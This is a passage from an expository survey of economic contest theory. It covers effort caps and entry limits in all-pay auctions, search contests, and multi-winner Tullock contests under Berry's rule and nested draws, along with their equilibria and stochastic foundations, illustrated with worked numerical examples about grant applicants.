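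Caps can also raise effort when costs are linear, if valuations are commonly known and unequal. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows this for two lobbyists competing for one political favour. Suppose that they value it at 100 and 50, like the unequal pair in the previous section. Without a cap, total spending again averages 37.5, and the weaker lobbyist spends nothing half of the time. A cap between 25 and 50 leaves the average at 37.5 but changes the pattern of spending. Under a cap of 40, for example, both lobbyists spend either up to 30 or exactly 40. Under any cap below 25, both always spend the full amount, because a fifty-fifty chance is worth 25 to the weaker lobbyist, which is more than the cap. A cap of 24 therefore raises total spending to 48, while caps below 18.75 reduce it. Caps between 18.75 and 25 raise spending, but they also give the favour to the weaker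 lobbyist half of the time instead of a quarter. Che and Gale conclude that limits on campaign contributions could increase contributions and still lead to worse decisions.

A cap can also raise total effort when there are two prizes. Suppose applicants A, B and C compete for two grants, value a grant at 10, 8 and 5 days of work respectively, and know each other's values. Without a cap, they work 8.6 days in total on average. If nobody may work more than 3.3 days, all three work that long and each has a two-in-three chance of a grant. That chance is worth 3.33 days to C, just enough to take part, and total effort rises to 9.9 days. A's payoff falls from 5 days to 3.4, and B's from 3 to 2.

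The effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to everyone. Pastine and Pastine (2011), in *All-Pay Contests with Constraints*, extended Siegel's payoff theorem to contestants with individual limits and found that, under general conditions, only the marginal contestant's limit affects payoffs. If A alone could work at most 7 days, nobody's payoff would change. If C alone could work at most 3, the threshold would drop from 5 days to 3, A's payoff would rise to 7 and B's to 5, and C's would stay at zero. Under a common cap, A and B cannot escape a tie with C by working slightly longer, so they lose this advantage.

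Olszewski and Siegel explain why tightening a cap affects small and large contests so differently. Each of the two lobbyists faces the other, so they have different opponents, and a slightly tighter cap can abruptly move the weaker one from complete inactivity to competing. In a large contest everyone faces nearly the same competition, so a slightly tighter cap changes behaviour only slightly. Contestants with private valuations drawn from the same distribution also face the same competition, even if there are few of them.

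A cap on effort can raise total effort when contestants' private valuations come from different distributions. Sahuguet found that, with two contestants whose valuations are uniformly distributed up to different maximums, a cap slightly below the highest effort they would make without it raises total effort. The gain is very small.

Whether a cap raises spending also depends on the contestants' valuations. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap always reduces expected spending, calculated before valuations are settled, although it may raise spending for particular valuations. An organiser who sets one cap for many different contests should therefore not count on the increase that Che and Gale describe.

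Caps have mixed effects in other variations. *On the effects of bid caps in all-pay auctions* (Chen, 2019) studies contestants who have related private information about the value of a prize, and identifies an effect that weakens competition if the cap is low and strengthens it if the cap is high. *Caps in Sequential Contests* (Megidish and Sela, 2014) finds that caps raise expected total effort when two players compete for two identical prizes one after the other.

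Many limits in practice are soft. A team may exceed a salary cap if it pays a tax, and an applicant can take unpaid leave to find more hours. Olszewski and Siegel show that in large contests a soft cap always lowers effort. Each contestant in effect chooses how much cost to bear, and a soft cap leaves that choice unchanged but reduces the effort that results from it. Only a hard cap draws others in, because it prevents the keenest contestants from setting themselves apart. If luck also helps decide who wins, total effort is highest with no cap, according to *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*.

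An organiser can also leave effort unlimited but pool results, treating a range of ranks as equal. *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2026) studies exams that report only the band containing a student's rank. This changes both who gets which place and how hard students work. Using parameters estimated from data, the 2022 working paper by Krishna and colleagues finds that pooling a large share of the lowest performers makes some students better off and none worse off.

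### Limits on who may enter

Funding agencies often ask for a short letter of intent and invite only the most promising applicants to write a full proposal. Those who get through face fewer rivals, but they also learn that these rivals are good.

*Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies this rule for contestants with private abilities and concludes that everybody works hardest when the organiser admits all of them. However, its calculation of contestants' beliefs ignores what a contestant's own admission reveals about the others' abilities. An applicant of modest ability who is admitted can infer that some rivals were weaker still, and accounting for this reverses the conclusion.

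An extra minute of work matters only when an applicant is level with the critical rival. With k prizes, an applicant in that position ranks k-th or (k+1)-th, and so is certain to get through as long as the organiser admits at least k + 1 people. Exclusion therefore removes only cases in which the extra minute would have been wasted. If A(v) is the chance of admission at valuation v, the condition for equilibrium effort becomes

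b′(v) = v·H′(v)/A(v).

Since A(v) is at most 1, effort rises faster with valuation than it does when everyone enters.

Suppose three applicants compete for one grant, with valuations uniform between 0 and 100 hours. If all three enter, an applicant with a valuation of 50 works for 8 hours and one with a valuation of 100 works for 67. If only the two with the highest valuations enter, these efforts rise to 15 and 77 hours, and average total effort rises from 50 hours to 62. To admit the right two, the organiser must rank the applicants correctly before they do any work. If applicants instead earn admission through a first round of effort, that effort may reveal something about their valuations, and Sun and colleagues find that the simple kind of equilibrium, in which effort rises with ability in both rounds, does not exist.

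### Contestants who search for a good result

In some contests, effort consists of repeated attempts. For example, a firm builds one prototype after another, sees how good each one is, and decides when to stop and submit the best. The threshold is then the level of quality at which a contestant stops.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, solve this game for N identical contestants. Each attempt costs c and produces a quality drawn at random from a distribution F. Nobody sees the others' attempts, and the highest submitted quality wins a prize W. If the number of attempts is unlimited, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which everybody stops at the first result above a quality λ given by

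1 − F(λ) = N·c/W.

The reasoning resembles the zero-payoff argument for identical contestants in the all-pay auction. A contestant who stopped at exactly λ would win nothing, because everyone else submits something better. Since the contestant is indifferent at λ between stopping and making another attempt, another attempt must also be worth zero on average, net of its cost. An attempt exceeds λ with probability 1 − F(λ) and then wins W with probability 1/N, so its expected prize, (1 − F(λ))·W/N, must equal its cost.

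Suppose that three firms compete for a prize worth 100 hours and that each attempt takes five hours. Each firm keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 15 per cent. This takes 6.7 attempts, or 33 hours, on average, so the three firms together use up the whole value of the prize, whatever the distribution of quality. This complete dissipation occurs without deliberate randomising, because the search itself makes each firm's result unpredictable.

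With several prizes, let W̄ be the average prize over all N contestants, counting those who get nothing, and let W_N be the prize for coming last. The threshold becomes

1 − F(λ) = c/(W̄ − W_N).

A result above the threshold is equally likely to take any rank, so it is worth the average prize. A result exactly at the threshold always comes last and is worth W_N. The average prize and W_N are therefore the only features of the prizes that matter, unlike in contests where contestants choose their effort directly. If the three firms compete for two prizes of 100 hours each, the average is 66.7 hours, and they keep searching until they find a result in the top 7.5 per cent. They would do the same for one prize of 200 hours, or for prizes of 150 and 50. Prizes of 100, 50 and 50 also add up to 200, but the last firm gets 50 hours, so firms accept anything in the top 30 per cent and use 50 hours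 on searching in total instead of 200.

If attempts are unlimited, adding a rival always lowers the threshold, because each contestant's chance of winning falls. If each contestant has only a few attempts, there is also an opposing effect. The contestants' combined effort is then worth less than the prize, so each has something to lose and responds to a new rival by rejecting results that would have been good enough before. Suppose the prize is worth 100 hours and each firm has two attempts and submits the better one. If an attempt takes two hours, adding a third firm raises the threshold from the 85th percentile of quality to the 89th. If it takes 20 hours, the threshold falls from the 48th percentile to the 47th. In general, the threshold rises with the number of contestants up to some point and then falls. Curtis Taylor studied this contest in 1995 and stated that the threshold always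 falls, but his derivation left out the second effect. Ozdenoren and Erkurt correct the error, as does an independent 2026 paper by Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor.

An organiser who wants the best possible result, net of the prize, should admit only two contestants if attempts are unlimited. The expected total number of attempts is W/c however many contestants there are, so adding contestants only makes each of them settle for a worse result. If an attempt costs a twentieth of the prize, the best submission lies on average 3.3 percentage points below the top of the distribution with two contestants and 4.5 points below it with ten. Earlier work also recommended two contestants, on the grounds that each extra rival weakens everyone's incentive to invest. If each contestant has only a few attempts, however, more contestants do mean more attempts. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that a larger field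 is then better when very good results are rare but extremely valuable.

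## The Tullock contest with several winners

In the Tullock contest, an extra minute of effort makes a grant only slightly more likely, whereas in the all-pay auction a one-minute lead wins it. Identical contestants can therefore all choose the same effort without randomising, as long as the chance of winning does not depend too strongly on effort.

With one prize, a contestant whose effort is xᵢ wins with probability

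xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r),

or 1/n if nobody makes any effort. In terms of lottery tickets, x hours buy x^r of them, so at r = 2 an applicant who works twice as long as another holds four times as many.

### One winner

Suppose that all n contestants value the prize at V and know this. If one of them works x hours and the others y hours each, the first has an average payoff of

V·x^r / (x^r + (n − 1)·y^r) − x.

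At the best x, one more hour adds exactly one hour's worth of winning chances:

V·r·x^(r − 1)·(n − 1)·y^r / (x^r + (n − 1)·y^r)² = 1.

In a symmetric equilibrium x equals y, and the condition reduces to

x = rV(n − 1)/n².

When r = 1, four applicants who each value a single grant at 12 hours work 2.25 hours each. Together they work nine hours for a grant worth 12, and each has an average net gain worth 0.75 hours.

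### Berry's rule for several winners

Tullock's formula does not determine how to pick a second winner. According to Azrieli and Chambers, Berry was the first to extend it to several prizes, in *Rent-Seeking with Multiple Winners* (1993), because he was interested in regulators that award market franchises. Berry added up the effort in every possible group of k contestants. A contestant's chance of a prize is the sum of these totals over the groups that include them, divided by the sum over all groups.

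With four applicants and two grants there are six pairs, and each applicant belongs to three. If X is everyone's total effort, the six sums add up to 3X. The three pairs that include a given applicant count that applicant's effort x three times and each rival's effort once, which makes 3x + (X − x). The chance of a grant is therefore

(3x + X − x)/(3X) = x/X + (1/3)·(1 − x/X).

Clark and Riis (1996), in *A multi-winner nested rent-seeking contest*, rearranged Berry's formula in this way and considered it seriously flawed. The first term is the chance of winning an ordinary Tullock contest for one prize. The second is the chance of losing that contest, multiplied by one third. Effort affects only who wins the first grant, and the second goes to one of the three losers at random. In general, each loser of the first prize gets one of the other k − 1 prizes with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1), no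 matter how long they worked.

This makes equilibrium effort easy to find. The lottery is worth V(k − 1)/(n − 1) to anyone who loses the first prize, so winning that prize is worth only V(n − k)/(n − 1) more than losing it. Putting this amount in place of V in the one-winner formula gives, at r = 1,

x = V(n − k)/n².

In the example, the lottery is worth four hours to a loser, so the applicants compete for the other eight and work 1.5 hours each. That is less than the 2.25 hours they would work if there were only one grant.

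Berry concluded that regulators who allow more winners cause less waste. Under this rule, total effort never exceeds the value of one prize, however many contestants and prizes there are. This also seemed to explain why Tullock's model predicts more rent seeking than people observe. Clark and Riis replied that the result comes entirely from the way the rule selects winners.

Chowdhury and Kim (2017), in *Small, yet Beautiful*, defend the rule by pointing out that a panel could produce the same winning probabilities by eliminating losers one at a time, with effort counting in every round. When m contestants remain, each one's probability of elimination is the others' share of total effort, divided by m − 1. This matches Berry's formula when all rivals work equally long, which is enough for analyzing a symmetric equilibrium.

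Effort still has a weak influence in this procedure. If the other three applicants all work, an idle applicant is eliminated in the first round with probability one third, compared with one quarter for an applicant who works as long as the others. The idle applicant survives both rounds with probability one third, as in the lottery. Berry's rule may therefore suit a process that only loosely screens out weak entries, but it does not describe a panel that looks for the best proposals.

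### Drawing winners one at a time

Clark and Riis suggested what they called one of many reasonable alternatives. Contestants choose their effort once. The panel then holds a Tullock draw for the first prize, removes the winner's tickets, and repeats the draw among the remaining contestants until it has awarded all k prizes. This is the nested Tullock contest, and most later work on several winners uses it.

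The procedure relies on a property of ticket rules known in choice theory as Luce's axiom. Removing one contestant leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, proves a converse for three or more contestants. If a rule has this property, and more effort always helps anyone not yet certain to win, it must be a ticket rule in which each contestant's number of tickets depends only on their own effort.

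To find the equilibrium, suppose that everyone works x hours and one applicant considers working 1 per cent longer. The extra work buys r per cent more tickets. In a draw with m contestants left, this lowers the applicant's chance of losing by r/m per cent. Over all k draws, the chance of losing every time falls by

r·(1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)) per cent.

That chance was (n − k)/n to begin with, because k of the n equally hard-working contestants win. The fall in the chance of losing, multiplied by V, must equal the cost of the extra work, which is 1 per cent of x. Hence

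x = rV × ((n − k)/n) × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

With four applicants, two grants, V = 12 and r = 1, each applicant spends 12 × 1/2 × (1/4 + 1/3) = 3.5 hours in equilibrium, more than twice as much as under Berry's rule.

| Four applicants, V = 12, r = 1 | One grant | Two grants, Berry | Two grants, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per applicant | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Total effort | 9 | 6 | 14 |
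| Chance of a grant | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average payoff | 0.75 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance for somebody who does nothing | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The gap is wider with ten applicants for three grants, each worth 100 hours to every applicant. Each applicant works seven hours under Berry's rule and 23.5 in the nested contest. As the number of contestants grows and the number of prizes stays fixed, total effort in the nested contest approaches kV, the full value of the prizes, just as it does with one prize.

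The choice of rule can also reverse the advice to organisers. Qiang Fu and Jingfeng Lu found in 2009 that, with nested draws, one large contest produces more effort than several small ones with the same prizes. Chowdhury and Kim show that the opposite is true under Berry's rule. In the example, if the organiser split the four applicants into two pairs, each competing for one grant, total effort would be 12 hours, compared with 14 hours in a single nested contest and six in a single contest under Berry's rule.

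### How strongly effort can count

In these formulas, effort rises in proportion to r while the chance of winning stays at k/n. If r is large enough, contestants would lose by taking part. In the nested contest, somebody who does nothing wins nothing as long as at least k rivals work, so equilibrium effort cannot exceed kV/n. This gives the condition

r ≤ k / [(n − k) × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))].

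With four applicants and two grants, the limit is 12/7, or about 1.71. At that limit, each applicant works six hours for an even chance of a grant worth 12. With one grant, the limit is n/(n − 1), or 4/3 for four applicants. The second grant raises the limit because it doubles each applicant's chance of winning but raises effort by only 56 per cent.

Breaking even is also sufficient for an equilibrium. If the rivals all exert the same effort, then as a contestant's own effort rises from zero, the payoff may fall at first, but it then climbs to a single peak and falls after that. Doing nothing is therefore the only alternative that could beat the peak.

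Under Berry's rule, the limit on r is 4/3 regardless of the number of grants. At that limit, an applicant works two hours and has an average payoff of four hours, which is also what someone who does nothing gets from the lottery.

Schweinzer and Segev (2008), in *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests*, proved the one-prize condition and examined how far an organiser can raise the limit by dividing the prize money. They found that, if no prize is larger than the one ranked above it, no division supports a symmetric equilibrium with fixed positive effort when r exceeds

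(n − 1)/(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For four contestants this is 2.77, which is also the limit for three equal prizes. Schweinzer and Segev recommend a single prize unless r is too high for the equilibrium to exist with one, and several prizes only in that case. They also let the cost of effort rise as hours worked to the power b, in which case the limits apply to r/b. With b = 2, the one-prize limit for four contestants doubles to 8/3.

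### Beyond the limit

When r is above the limit, one possibility is that some contestants stay out. In a contest for one prize, a contestant who holds a share s of the tickets works rVs(1 − s) hours at the best response, and the chance of winning is worth Vs. Taking part pays only if

s ≥ (r − 1)/r.

At r = 1.5, every active contestant needs at least a third of the tickets, so at most three can be active. In the one-grant example, three applicants work four hours each and just break even, while the fourth does nothing. When r exceeds 2, there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts. Each active contestant would need more than half of the tickets, so at most one could be active, but that contestant would cut effort to almost nothing and somebody else would then overtake.

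*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) allows each contestant to have a different r. When only a few contestants have an r between 1 and 2, its algorithms quickly determine whether an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists.

Contestants may also stay out when there are several prizes. With four applicants, two grants and r = 2, there is an equilibrium in which three applicants work 6.7 hours each for a two-in-three chance of a grant worth 12 hours, which leaves them 1.3 hours ahead on average. The fourth would lose on average by joining them at any level of effort. Any of the four can be the one who stays out, so identical contestants may get different payoffs.

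The other possibility is that contestants choose their effort at random. In their 1994 paper on two contestants and one prize, Baye and colleagues showed why Tullock's formula seems to predict that rivals together put in more effort than the prize is worth. At r = 3 and V = 12, the formula gives nine hours each, or 18 in total. But each contestant would then lose three hours on average and could avoid the loss by doing nothing, so these efforts are not an equilibrium.

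Baye and colleagues proved that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists whenever effort comes in whole units. For example, if two contestants compete for a prize worth three units and r = 3, each chooses zero effort with probability 1/7, one unit with probability 3/7, and two units with probability 3/7. Each choice has an expected payoff of 3/14. Total effort averages 2.6 units, or 86 per cent of the prize. Average total effort can never exceed the value of the prize, since each contestant can always choose zero effort. When contestants can choose any effort, average total effort equals the full value of the prize.

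For several prizes, Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014) proved in *Contests with endogenous entry* that the nested contests they studied, in which identical contestants pay a cost to enter, always have a symmetric equilibrium, possibly with random effort. But Fu, Wu and Zhu (2022) wrote in *On equilibrium existence in generalized multi-prize nested lottery contests* that earlier studies typically solved the first-order condition and took the result as the equilibrium, and they supplied a formal proof of existence. A year later, in *On equilibrium uniqueness in generalized multi-prize nested lottery contests*, the same three economists showed that the equilibrium they study is unique when contestants are identical. This cannot hold for every value of r, because the example with r = 2 has at least four equilibria.

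A mixed equilibrium can look like a threshold strategy. *Nested Tullock contests with nonmonotone prizes* describes contests in which a lower rank can bring a larger prize. In one type of equilibrium, every contestant exerts no effort with some probability and otherwise exerts a single fixed level of effort. All contestants have the same valuation, so chance determines which of them exert effort.

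### Private valuations

Now suppose that valuations are private, that there is one prize, and that r = 1. Let Y be the rivals' total effort, which is uncertain, and let E stand for an average over its possible values. A contestant with valuation v who makes some effort chooses the x that satisfies

v·E[Y/(x + Y)²] = 1.

In the all-pay auction, the corresponding condition was easy to solve because a contestant only had to outrank the critical rival, and the chance of doing so did not depend on anyone's effort. In the Tullock contest, every rival's exact effort matters, so the unknown rule that turns valuations into effort appears inside the average. This rule usually has no formula. According to *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), nobody had found one even for contestants with the same distribution of valuations and r of at most 1. That paper computes strategies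 numerically for two contestants with r equal to 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

A formula does exist if there are two contestants and only two possible valuations. Suppose that each applicant values the grant at 100 or 50 hours, with equal probability. Write x_H for the effort at a valuation of 100 and x_L for the effort at 50. Multiplying the condition above by x gives

x = v·[1/8 + (1/2)·x_H·x_L/(x_H + x_L)²]

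at both valuations. The bracket is the same for both, so effort is proportional to valuation. An applicant with a valuation of 100 works for 23.6 hours and one with a valuation of 50 for 11.8.

If the two applicants knew each other's valuations, one with a valuation of 100 would work 25 hours against an equal and 22.2 against a weaker rival. The average is again 23.6, so private information does not change average effort here. In general it can raise or lower effort, and *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) cites Cédric Wasser's finding that there is no general ranking. With three possible valuations the brackets differ, and this method no longer works.

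Effort rises with valuation even where there is no formula for it. The left side of the condition for effort grows with v and shrinks as x grows, so a contestant with a higher valuation must work longer to satisfy the condition. At r = 1 each extra hour adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so effort rises smoothly.

This can change when r is above 1, because the first hours of effort bring increasing returns. Suppose r = 2 and the only rival is certain to work 20 hours. An applicant with a valuation below 40 hours does best to stay out. At 40 hours the best effort jumps to 20, since any smaller positive effort gives the applicant less than half of the tickets and therefore a loss. Above 40 hours, the best effort rises with valuation.

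According to *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017), Mark Fey was the first to prove, in 2008, that an equilibrium exists for the simple lottery with private information. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) reports that Christian Ewerhart then proved there is exactly one equilibrium in fixed rules when the number of tickets is a concave function of effort, which for Tullock's function means r is at most 1, and that Ewerhart and Federico Quartieri later found a uniqueness condition that covers a wider class of contests. For r above 1, Ori Haimanko proved in 2021 that an equilibrium exists if contestants may randomise, but according to the numerical study from 2022, nobody had shown that one exists without randomising.

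Researchers can also use data to test whether effort rises with valuation. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) does this for Tullock contests, including ones in which each extra hour is easier than the last.

### When contestants with low valuations drop out

The first minute of work is worth most when rivals work little, and if all rivals do nothing, even that minute could win the whole prize. So when all valuations come from the same distribution, nobody with a positive valuation stays out for certain. If a noticeable share of contestants stayed out, all the rivals would sometimes be idle, and anyone who had planned to stay out would gain by working for a minute.

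A contestant with a low valuation may drop out if some rivals are certain to work. Suppose applicants A, B and C, with commonly known valuations of 10, 8 and 5 days, compete for one grant at r = 1. If C stayed out, A and B would together work 1/(1/10 + 1/8) = 4.4 days. C's first minute of work would then add 5/4.4 ≈ 1.1 minutes to its expected winnings, which is more than the minute worked, so C takes part. With a valuation of 4 days, C would stay out. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives the general condition that one of three contestants stays out if its cost of effort divided by its valuation exceeds the sum of the same ratios for the other two.

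The same thing happens with private valuations. In Ding's example of an all-pay auction, where contestant 2 values the prize at 2 and contestant 1's valuation v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, contestant 1 made no effort below a valuation of 0.61. Under Tullock's rule with r = 1, contestant 2 always makes an effort of 0.28. Contestant 1 stays out only when v is below 0.28, and otherwise makes an effort of

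√(0.28·v) − 0.28,

which starts at zero and reaches 0.25 at the highest valuation. Luck thus draws more of the weaker types into the contest, while the strongest work much less than in the all-pay auction, where contestant 1's effort rose to 0.79.

Free tickets can also lead contestants to make no effort, even when all contestants are alike. Yu's general formula allows contestants to hold some tickets without any effort. Suppose two applicants each have five free tickets and earn one more with each hour of work. If an applicant values the grant at v hours of work, the first minute of work brings an expected gain worth at most v/20 minutes, so an applicant who values the grant at less than 20 hours does no work.

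### A version with exact solutions

Some economists have changed the model to make it solvable. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* lets the prize depend on the winner's effort and obtains a unique equilibrium with a simple formula that does not depend on the number of contestants. Sorokin and Matros instead replace Tullock's function. They study two contestants and one prize worth 1, and give a contestant with effort x against a rival with effort y a chance of winning equal to

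1/2 + (x − y)·(c − b(x + y) + a·x·y),

cut off at 0 and 1. The numbers a, b and c describe the contest, with b and c positive. Each contestant has a private cost θ per unit of effort, and a low cost has the same effect as a high valuation.

The formula contains the rival's effort only as y and y². To choose their own effort, a contestant therefore needs to know only two things about the rival, the average effort ȳ and the average squared effort m. The best effort is

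x = (c − a·m − θ) / (2·(b − a·ȳ)),

which is a straight line in θ. Sorokin and Matros prove that this equilibrium is unique. Contestants whose cost is above c − a·m stay out, which can happen when a is large.

If a is positive, extra effort by the contestant who is ahead makes the other's effort less effective, as it always does under Tullock's rule. Greater uncertainty about the rival's cost then lowers average effort, because a more variable rival has a higher m, which reduces the return to a contestant's own effort. If a is negative, extra effort by the leader makes the other's effort more effective, and uncertainty raises average effort. Sorokin and Matros give the example of firms whose research leaks to their rivals. Their exact solutions hold only when efforts are not so unequal that the cut-offs at 0 and 1 apply.

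## How the Tullock contest and the all-pay auction are connected

A panel that ranks proposals by quality and funds the k best can produce either an all-pay auction or a Tullock contest, depending on how luck affects quality. Without luck, the k highest efforts win, as in an all-pay auction. With a particular kind of luck, the chances of winning are exactly those of the nested Tullock contest, in which the panel draws winners one at a time.

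### Ranking by effort and luck

Suppose that every hour of work gives an applicant one new idea, that the quality of each idea is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that applicants submit only their best idea. Each idea is then equally likely to be the best, so if the applicants have 200 ideas between them, somebody who worked for 40 hours has a 20 per cent chance of getting the first grant. This is Tullock's rule with r = 1. The next grant goes to whoever has the best idea among the remaining applicants. Each of their ideas is equally likely to be the best, so their chances are again proportional to hours worked. The panel ranks all the proposals at once, but each applicant's chance of winning is the same as in the nested contest.

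For other values of r, let the performance of a contestant with effort x be

log x + ε/r,

where ε is luck, independent across contestants. It follows the type I extreme-value distribution, in which the chance that ε is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). This distribution describes the best of a large number of draws, like the best of many ideas.

To find the winning chances, turn each performance into a waiting time T = e^(−r·performance), so that the best performance has the shortest wait. Substituting the formula for performance gives

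Pr(T > t) = exp(−x^r·t),

which is the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate of x^r. If several contestants wait for such events, contestant i's comes first with probability xᵢ^r divided by the sum of everyone's x^r. An event with a constant rate has no memory, so after the first one the other contestants wait as if they had just started, and the same rule picks the next winner from among them.

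Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, derived Tullock's formula from luck of this kind. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, proved the result for several prizes by adapting Daniel McFadden's model of how consumers choose among products. They conclude that Tullock's rule suits contests that reward each contestant's best attempt, such as the long jump, which counts only each athlete's longest jump. It also suits a race for patents, where T is the time until a firm makes its discovery.

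The kind of luck matters as well as the amount. If a panel judges each proposal by its worst flaw, extreme results come from bad luck, and the panel in effect draws losers one at a time, with chances proportional to x^(−r). With ten applicants, three grants worth 100 hours each, and r = 0.5, each applicant works 16.4 hours under this rule. Each works 11.8 hours in the nested contest, where a single lucky idea can put an applicant who worked little in the top three.

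Luck can also be added to effort instead of to its logarithm. The first minute of work then no longer has a special value, and contestants may not work at all. Suppose that two contestants value a prize at 100 hours, and that their chances depend on the difference between their efforts through the logistic curve. If a ten-hour lead gives a contestant less than a 60 per cent chance, neither works. Ewerhart and Sun found in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that at most one contestant works in such contests unless luck is small, in which case at least some contestants choose their effort at random.

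### What happens as luck disappears

As r grows, ε/r shrinks and a small lead in effort wins more reliably. An applicant who works 10 per cent longer than a single rival wins 52 per cent of the time at r = 1, 72 per cent at r = 10 and 99.99 per cent at r = 100.

With two identical contestants and one prize, fixed efforts stop being an equilibrium once r exceeds 2. The contestants then have to randomise, as in the all-pay auction, even though luck disappears only as r goes to infinity.

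*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) shows that, for any finite r above 2, contestants in a symmetric equilibrium of the Tullock contest choose from an infinite list of separate effort levels that get closer and closer to zero. In the all-pay auction, by contrast, a contestant may choose any effort between 0 and V. If r is 2.5 and the prize is worth 100 hours, a contestant in the Tullock contest works for 55.6 hours with a probability of 89 per cent, for 7.2 hours with 9 per cent, for 1.4 hours with 1.6 per cent, and so on. A contestant who worked for 30 hours would lose 3.3 hours on average, because 30 hours rarely beats 55.6 and is far more than is needed to beat 7.2.

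Both contestants choose 55.6 hours in 79 per cent of these contests, and their total effort then exceeds the value of the prize. In the all-pay auction, total effort exceeds the value of the prize half of the time. Average total effort is 100 hours in both.

Ewerhart also gives approximate formulas for the Tullock equilibrium. With effort measured as a fraction y of the prize's value, each level y in the list has a probability of about 4y/r, and the next level is about 4y/(r + 2) lower. When r is large, the levels are close together and each one's probability nearly equals the gap below it, so the distribution approaches the uniform distribution of the all-pay auction.

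### When the payoffs are the same

As r rises, average payoffs match those of the all-pay auction well before the strategies do. Baye and colleagues proved that, at every r above 2, two identical contestants have an equilibrium in which their total effort equals the value of the prize on average. At r = 2.5, someone who works twice as long as their rival still loses 15 per cent of the time, yet the average payoff in this equilibrium is zero, as it is in the all-pay auction, where the higher effort always wins.

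Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, extended this to two or more contestants with different valuations and to a wider class of success functions, in which the chance of winning responds strongly enough to effort. For example, suppose three contestants value a prize at 100, 50 and 40 hours, and r = 2.5. In such an equilibrium, the first chooses from Ewerhart's list of effort levels, scaled to a prize of 50 hours, and so usually works for 27.8 hours. The second chooses from the same list half of the time and otherwise stays idle. The third never works.

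Nobody has a reason to deviate. A contestant who values the prize at 50 just breaks even against a rival who uses the list, so the second contestant breaks even at every level, and the third, who values the prize less, would lose by joining in. The first wins for certain when the second is idle, which is worth 50 hours on average, and the first's other wins just cover the effort on average. The payoffs are 50, 0 and 0, and total effort averages 37.5 hours, exactly as in the all-pay auction.

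There may be other equilibria with different payoffs. Ewerhart's *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* gives conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and total effort as the all-pay auction. In a seminar listed by the Tinbergen Institute, Ewerhart also presented a result that at most one contestant has a positive payoff in any equilibrium of a contest where contestants who know a rival's effort always want either to outbid it or to stay out.

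These results all concern contests for one prize. For several prizes, the literature has shown that equilibria exist, but not that their payoffs match those of the all-pay auction. The break-even condition in the previous section shows that any match must start at a higher r. If k + 1 identical contestants compete for k prizes, they have an equilibrium in fixed efforts with positive payoffs until r reaches 2 for one prize, 2.4 for two, 2.8 for three and 9.9 for thirty, whereas their payoffs in the all-pay auction would be zero.

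### Luck that contestants choose

Researchers can partly choose how much luck affects their results by picking a safe or a risky project. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) let identical contestants choose both their effort and any random change to their output that keeps its average the same and never makes it negative.

If effort has a constant cost per hour, this model is another form of the all-pay auction. In the earlier example, three applicants each value one of two grants at 10 days. In the all-pay auction they choose their effort at random and work for 6.7 days on average. In this model there is an equilibrium in which everyone works for exactly 6.7 days and takes risks that spread the quality of the proposals between 0 and 10. The distribution of quality and the chances of winning are the same in both, so an observer who saw only the proposals could not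 tell whether the applicants had chosen random effort or risky projects.

If each extra hour is harder than the last, contestants would rather put in a steady effort on a risky project than randomize their effort. Their effort then satisfies x·c′(x) = pV, where c(x) is the cost of effort x, p is the share of contestants who win, and V is the value of a prize. When cost rises with the square of effort, contestants' effort uses up half of the prizes' value, and they keep the rest. If they could not take risks, they would keep nothing.

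### Large contests with a bar for performance

In a very large contest, luck averages out across contestants but still affects each of them. The winners are again those whose performance exceeds a market-clearing threshold, and Azrieli and Chambers call the resulting chances of winning a random performance function.

Their model is testable because it implies that stiffer competition lowers the success rate either at every level of effort or at none. They also prove that, when luck is added to effort, the chances of winning determine the whole distribution of luck, up to a constant added to everyone's performance.

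Effort is easy to derive if all contestants value a prize at V. Let e be the expected quality of a proposal in points, c(e) the hours it takes, and L(t) the chance that luck adds t points or less, with density ℓ. If everybody chooses e*, the bar s must be z points above e*, where z is the amount of luck that a share p of contestants exceeds. One contestant cannot move the bar, so an expected quality of e brings an average payoff of

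V·(1 − L(s − e)) − c(e).

At the best e, the derivative is zero, which gives c′(e) = V·ℓ(s − e). Since everybody makes the same choice,

c′(e*) = V·ℓ(z).

The marginal cost of quality equals the value of a prize times the probability density of luck at the level that just reaches the bar. An extra point of quality helps a contestant only if they would otherwise have missed the bar by less than a point, and the density measures how likely such a narrow miss is.

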